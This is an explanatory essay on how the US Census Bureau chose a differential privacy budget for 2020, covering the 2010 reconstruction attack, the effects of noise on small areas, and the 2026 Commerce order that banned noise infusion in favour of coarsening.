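Informed consent requires people to know roughly what could happen to them, and an epsilon value alone does not tell them. Someone who agrees to "differential privacy with ε = 4" without knowing what 4 allows has therefore not given informed consent. People shouldn't need a mathematics degree to make an informed choice, as Route Fifty's *People want data privacy but don't always know what they're getting* (2020) argues.

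One reply is that people often consent to things they cannot evaluate. A patient who takes a 20-milligram tablet doesn't know why the dose isn't 200. She relies on the doctor who prescribed it and the regulator that approved it. Xiong and colleagues make a similar argument from privacy policies. Hardly anyone reads them, but experts often discover when a company's privacy practices are inadequate, and lawsuits may follow. Xiong and colleagues think users are likewise unlikely to judge epsilon themselves and will rely on experts to say whether a value is appropriate.

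Outsiders have uncovered a company's epsilon at least once, when Tang and colleagues extracted Apple's values from its software. But they can't extract epsilon from a hospital's statistics or a company's internal database in the same way.

The comparison with medicine also leaves out why a patient's reliance is reasonable. A regulator has examined trials at the dose she takes, and her doctor is supposed to act in her interest. No regulator approves epsilon values, and the organisation that picks one usually benefits from a larger value. Experts also disagree widely about which values are normal, so a person who wanted to defer to them would not know which expert to follow. The reply would be much stronger if a regulator approved values, or if an independent body checked them and published its reasons.

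An expert cannot make the whole decision about epsilon. A value that is harmless for most employees may be dangerous for one whose manager would retaliate, and only she knows that. She can act on that knowledge without understanding epsilon if she is told who will hold her real answers, what the published figures could lead someone to believe about her, and how much of that she can avoid by not taking part.

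People cannot always refuse to take part. In half of the scenarios that Nanayakkara and colleagues tested, the survey was compulsory, and people could avoid the risk only by giving a false answer. People given this version were somewhat more likely to answer truthfully than people given the voluntary version were to take part. Their truthful answers were not consent, because they had no way to refuse, and the same is true of answers to a national census.

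## Who set epsilon for the 2020 US census, and what came of it?

People in the United States have to answer the census, and Title 13 of the US Code makes it a crime for Census Bureau staff to publish data that identify the person who supplied them. But the Bureau also has to publish detailed statistics. States draw voting districts from its counts of people by race, ethnicity and voting age in each of nearly six million census blocks, and the federal government uses census figures to distribute at least $675 billion a year.

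For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which meant exchanging the records of some households with those of households elsewhere before making its tables. It kept the details secret because anyone who knew them could partly undo the protection. Users could not tell how much swapping had changed a figure, and most ignored the question.

According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that methods of this kind would not protect the 2020 census against known attacks. The main public evidence for that decision is an attack that the Bureau's researchers simulated on the 2010 tables.

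### The attack on the 2010 tables

The Bureau published more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each resident. Some tables count the people on a block by sex and age group, separately for each race. If a table shows exactly one Asian man aged 30 to 34 on a block, the Bureau has in effect published his record without his name. When the tables don't reveal a record this directly, a computer can treat each published figure as an equation and search for a set of records that satisfies all of them.

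Bureau researchers did this for the whole country. In their first results, 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched the age, sex, race and ethnicity of a real person on the same block. They then matched the records to commercial files of names and addresses, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. With a more accurate list of names, the number rose to 179 million, or 58%.

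Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2021 that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance. They calculated that an attacker who guessed ages and sexes at random, and gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, would match somebody about 40% of the time. Random guesses match this often because an invented person can match anyone on the block. If there were 160 equally common combinations of age and sex, a random combination would match somebody 47% of the time on a block of 100 people, but only 6% of the time on a block of ten.

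Two other objections are about what a match proves. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each gives the reconstructed people different identities. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critical history of the Bureau's decision, accepts that simple arithmetic on a few tables can reconstruct the records for most blocks. But it points out that the Bureau made those tables from already swapped records, so even a perfect reconstruction recovers only the swapped version.

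The Bureau's researchers tried to answer these objections in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), using age groups instead of exact ages. On 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was right. On those blocks, 3.4 million people had a race and ethnicity that differed from their block's most common combination. An attacker who already knew who lived on the block could infer these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

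This is much better evidence than the original match rates. Someone who guessed the most common race on the block would be wrong about every one of the 3.4 million, so chance cannot explain the 95%. The result also suggests that swapping left most of their records unchanged. But the 58% figure still includes an unknown number of chance matches, and the new result covers only race and ethnicity. Whether revealing those amounts to serious harm depends on the person. The only family of its ethnicity on a block may care a great deal, although its neighbours probably know already.

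### How a committee arrived at 19.61

The Census Bureau replaced swapping with a differentially private system called the TopDown Algorithm. It adds noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, then adjusts the noisy counts until they agree with one another and none is negative. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes setting the privacy budget as a job for policymakers. The programmers therefore left the total and its division among the counts to the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee.

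Abowd and colleagues report that the committee generally asked for the smallest privacy loss that would still meet a minimum standard of accuracy, whereas the usual advice is to fix the privacy loss and then get as much accuracy as possible. The best-known standard came from the needs of the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in drawing districts. In any area with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the share in the Bureau's confidential file at least 95% of the time.

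The Bureau ran the system on the 2010 records and published the output as demonstration data so that outsiders could judge the results. The versions it released in 2020 had a total ε of 4.5. Users complained that the figures for small places were too inaccurate, and in April 2021 the Bureau released a version at 12.2. That June, after more complaints, the committee chose 19.61 for the real redistricting data, which came out in August. The Bureau quoted the final value at δ = 10^(−10).

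The last increase in ε, from 12.2 to 19.61, was smaller than it looks. It multiplied e^ε by about 1,650 but only roughly doubled ρ, the parameter the Bureau used for its privacy accounting. If the budget were divided in the same way, the typical noise would be about a third smaller.

The final ρ was 2.63, with 2.56 allocated to data on people and 0.07 to data on housing. The division among counts mattered as much as the total. People who draw districts need accurate counts by race for the blocks and block groups they build districts from, while people who estimate the population between censuses need accurate ages for whole counties. Privacy budget allocated to one group's counts was not available for the other's, so the committee was also deciding which group would get less accurate data.

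The Bureau published some figures without noise: the state populations that determine seats in Congress, the number of housing units on each block, and the number and type of occupied institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Under differential privacy, publishing exact figures counts as infinite privacy loss, which the 2.63 does not include.

It also leaves out later releases from the same census. The next large one, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, came out in 2023. Gomez and colleagues calculated a μ of 2.702 from the August 2022 budget, which corresponds to a ρ of about 3.65 if the noise behaves like ordinary Gaussian noise. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) argues that the Bureau's accounting for this file overstated the privacy loss. The Bureau could therefore have added less noise and kept nearly the same protection.

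### What the guarantee covers

Abowd and colleagues write that analysing only the pair of ε and δ values at δ = 10^(−10) gives a very incomplete picture of the protection. The Bureau still published that pair, partly because policymakers found the full range of pairs harder to understand. Critics then took the ε of 19.61 at face value. Terada and colleagues calculated what the same budget allows an attacker to do, and they conclude that nobody should judge the census's privacy protection mainly by the size of that number.

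Kifer, Abowd and colleagues found that an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can find at most 49% of his targets if the two records he is comparing may differ in every respect. The limits are tighter for an attacker who wants to learn a single fact, because many of the counts do not depend on that fact.

Suppose an attacker knows everything about Mary's census record except her race. Changing her race would not change her block's total population or its number of adults, so the privacy budget used for those counts cannot help him. If the counts that depend on race had a quarter of the budget, he could find at most 12% of his targets instead of 49%. Those counts probably had a larger share, because the committee gave priority to redistricting. Similarly, an attacker who knows Mary's block group but not her block learns nothing more about which block she lives in from the counts for block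 groups, counties or states.

The exact figures also limit the guarantee to comparisons between datasets that share those figures, so it does not hide which state Mary lives in from someone who knows where everyone else lives.

### What the noise did to small places

Noise matters most where counts are small, and most of the counts on a block are zero. The redistricting tables divide residents into 2,016 categories by living arrangement, voting age, ethnicity and race. Across all blocks, that makes almost 12 billion counts for about 330 million people.

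The noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but the Bureau does not publish negative counts. Suppose a block has 100 empty categories and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. About half of the noisy counts will be below zero. Replacing those with zero leaves an average of 0.8 people in each category, or 80 people who do not exist. The system must then remove people elsewhere to make the totals agree. The real algorithm does better than this by adjusting all the counts together, but Abowd and colleagues call controlling such errors the hardest part of building it.

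The privacy system tends to make small groups look larger and large groups look smaller. Christopher Kenny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the demonstration data systematically undercounted precincts that were mixed by race or party. They tested the system before the committee's final increase to the privacy budget. J. Tom Mueller and Alexis Santos-Lozada found in 2022 that the errors were disproportionately large for rural areas and non-White populations.

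*Census TopDown* (2022), which studied redistricting with reconstructed data from Texas, was more reassuring. It found that mapmakers could still draw districts of nearly equal population and that courts could still detect racially polarised voting. These results are compatible with the others because a district combines thousands of blocks, so most of the errors cancel out. A village has too few blocks for this to happen.

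The census also contains errors unrelated to privacy. Using a follow-up survey, the Bureau estimated that the 2020 census missed a net 5% of Hispanic residents and 3.3% of Black residents. These errors do not cancel out in large areas, so they matter more than the noise for a state or a city. On a single block the noise can easily be larger, and the Bureau advised users to combine blocks before drawing conclusions.

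Alabama sued the Bureau in March 2021 to stop it from using differential privacy in the redistricting data. A court refused to block the release that June, and Alabama later dropped the case. States then drew their maps from the noisy figures.

### The order of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, published as the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It bans noise infusion from every statistical product of the department's Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis, and defines the term as changing a dataset by adding random values to some of its entries. The two agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may suppress a figure only as a last resort. The agency's director and the department's lawyers must also review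 the laws that apply to each product before its release.

The department's order takes away the Bureau's main means of protecting records and sets no limit on the risk to individuals, but it leaves the confidentiality laws in force. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said in August that the Bureau still reads Title 13 as forbidding publications that allow someone to reconstruct and identify records. The critics of the 2010 attack therefore did not persuade the Bureau.

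The department gave accuracy and public trust as its reasons. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its products, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report. She did not reply when NPR asked for examples. The U.S. Census Bureau's August 2026 *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy.

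Bureau leaders gave a fuller account that month at the Joint Statistical Meetings, the main conference of American statisticians. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarises the session from data users' point of view. The officials said that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain, and that the White House budget office had raised the matter repeatedly. They offered anecdotes but no research to support this.

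A reasonable argument for the order is that coarsened figures are true. If the Bureau reports that a village has between 10 and 19 residents over 80, the true number is in that range, while a noisy count of 13 may be wrong. Someone who has to defend a number in court or at a town meeting may well prefer the range.

A rounded count, though true, can be less informative than a noisy one. Rounding to the nearest 10 changes a count by 2.5 on average, while Laplace noise at ε = 1 changes it by 1. Rounding can also reveal a person's data. Suppose an attacker knows that 14 people in a town, not counting Mary, have some trait. If the town's rounded count is 10, he learns that Mary doesn't have it, and if it is 20, he learns that she does. A noisy count would never let him be that certain.

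### Breweries and bottlers

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a protest that many other researchers co-signed, describes a similar problem with business data. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four firms, the Bureau publishes only combined figures, such as the number of people who work in beer-related firms in each town and the number who work in brewing across the county.

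Now suppose everyone knows the North Bend brewery employs 40 people, because it is a listed company and publishes its staff numbers. That one fact lets anyone work out the staff numbers of two other firms from combined figures that looked safe. If the Bureau reports 65 beer workers in North Bend, the town's bottling company has 25. If it reports 100 brewery workers in the county, the other brewery has 60.

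Abowd and colleagues had made the same criticism of suppression in 2022. An attacker who knows one of the hidden figures may be able to work out many of the others. Agencies can guard against facts they know to be public, but they cannot predict what others will publish later. Adding noise at a known epsilon limits the damage regardless of what is published.

The ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, because the Bureau counts them as noise infusion too, so it cannot return to its 2010 methods either. According to Jarosz and colleagues, officials said that random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, which rounds a number up or down by chance, remain acceptable because they leave the underlying records intact. This distinction is hard to defend, since probabilistic rounding also changes published figures at random, and adding Laplace noise to a finished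 count leaves the underlying records just as intact.

### What the Bureau has changed so far

In July the department told the public it would not discontinue any statistical product because of the order. Within weeks, officials at the conference conceded that the Bureau would no longer be able to publish some data it had released in the past, according to audience members' notes cited in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Both statements could be true if the products continue with fewer tables.

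The order applies only to new products, so the 2020 figures stay online. The Bureau's plans for the main products, as it and Jarosz and colleagues describe them, are:

| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027, followed by public comment |
| American Community Survey, one-year figures | New protection from the 2025 data onwards |
| American Community Survey, five-year figures | One year of new data at a time, complete with the 2029 figures |
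| County Business Patterns | Still looking for alternatives to noise |
| Jobs data based on state insurance records | Noise continues while agreements with 12 states require it |
| Most economic indicators | Little or no change, because they already use suppression |

The American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about income, housing, language and work, had the first visible delay. On August 4 the Bureau left the release date of the survey's 2025 one-year figures open while it looked for methods that comply with the order (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Releases Schedule for Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Statistics*, 2026). A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, blaming the order for the delay and asking him to resolve it.

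The figures came out on October 29. They cover areas with at least 65,000 people, with a smaller set of tables for areas of 20,000 or more, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2026). Smaller places depend on the five-year figures, which the Bureau expects to publish in January 2027, according to its December 4 *Census Bureau Statement on 2021-2025 American Community Survey 5-Year Estimates* (2026). The five-year figures will be a harder test, because coarsening loses the most detail where there are few people to group together.

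Rural areas have the most to lose from the order. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a briefing by the Association of Public Data Users, points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. The association adds that even some critics of the noise in the 2020 census are worried about the order. They had complained that noise made figures for small places unreliable, and the Bureau may now publish no such figures at all. Researchers can apply to see the detailed records in secure data centres, but a county planner is unlikely to have the time or money.

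The largest change would be to the 2030 redistricting data. Officials at the conference said the Bureau last published a redistricting file without noise in 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, told NPR he was "pretty sure" most mapmakers would find heavily coarsened data unusable. A new administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the Bureau has already had to change its research plans.

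### Who should have decided?

Dwork and her co-signers call the order political. They trace it to Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, and to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, who now heads the White House budget office. The group had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn whether individuals are citizens, even if the census included a citizenship question. Bureau officials denied in August that the order had political aims.

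The complaint matters more now than when the group first made it. Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, told a panel at Harvard that by October the budget office was reviewing proposals to add a citizenship question in 2030 and to classify noncitizens as nonresidents. Revealing a person's citizenship could be far more dangerous to her than revealing her age or race, and the Bureau would have to protect that answer by coarsening and suppression alone. The proposals do not prove why the department banned noise, but they would make any failure to protect the data more harmful.

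The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) takes no position on whether the order should stand. In the foundation's view, accountable policymakers should make the value judgment of how much risk to accept and how much accuracy to give up for it, and statisticians should determine which method meets that level of risk with the least damage to the data. The foundation thinks a department may legitimately decide how far published values can depart from the truth, though it concedes that the line between this decision and the choice of method is unclear here.

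Several speakers at the conference agreed that a department can give priority to accuracy, but said that banning a method is a technical decision. Their case is the stronger one. A department that only wanted more accurate figures could have told the Bureau to raise ρ until the noise was as small as it liked. The order instead rules out noise at every value of epsilon, including values so large that rounding to a whole number would remove nearly all of it. Such a ban makes sense if the department objects to altering any figure at all, but then it needed to show that users are better off with fewer figures, and it published no such comparison.

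The earlier decision also had limited accountability. A committee of Census Bureau officials chose an epsilon of 19.61, and the public could comment on demonstration data but not vote. Comments came mostly from people who use the data, and both increases in 2021 followed their complaints. People who only appear in the data had no comparable way to ask for a smaller epsilon.

The Bureau published its code and its budget, so outsiders could see what the committee had done. Terada and colleagues used them to trace 19.61 to the sum of two rounded numbers, and found that the code used a different conversion formula from the one in the Bureau's paper. Nobody could have checked the data swapping used in 2010 this way. But publication also lost the Bureau support. Desfontaines observes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010 and that users could no longer ignore the inaccuracy,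 which angered many who had long worked with altered data without having to think about it.

Coarsening again makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the data protect privacy. Users can see that a table has fewer rows, but they have no measure of how much the remaining rows reveal about a person. Officials say they will judge the risk of each product case by case. Outsiders may be able to check the risk themselves using demonstration data planned for 2027, in which the Bureau intends to include a simulated version of its confidential file. Researchers could attack the coarsened tables as the Bureau attacked the 2010 tables, then check their guesses against the simulated file without exposing anyone.
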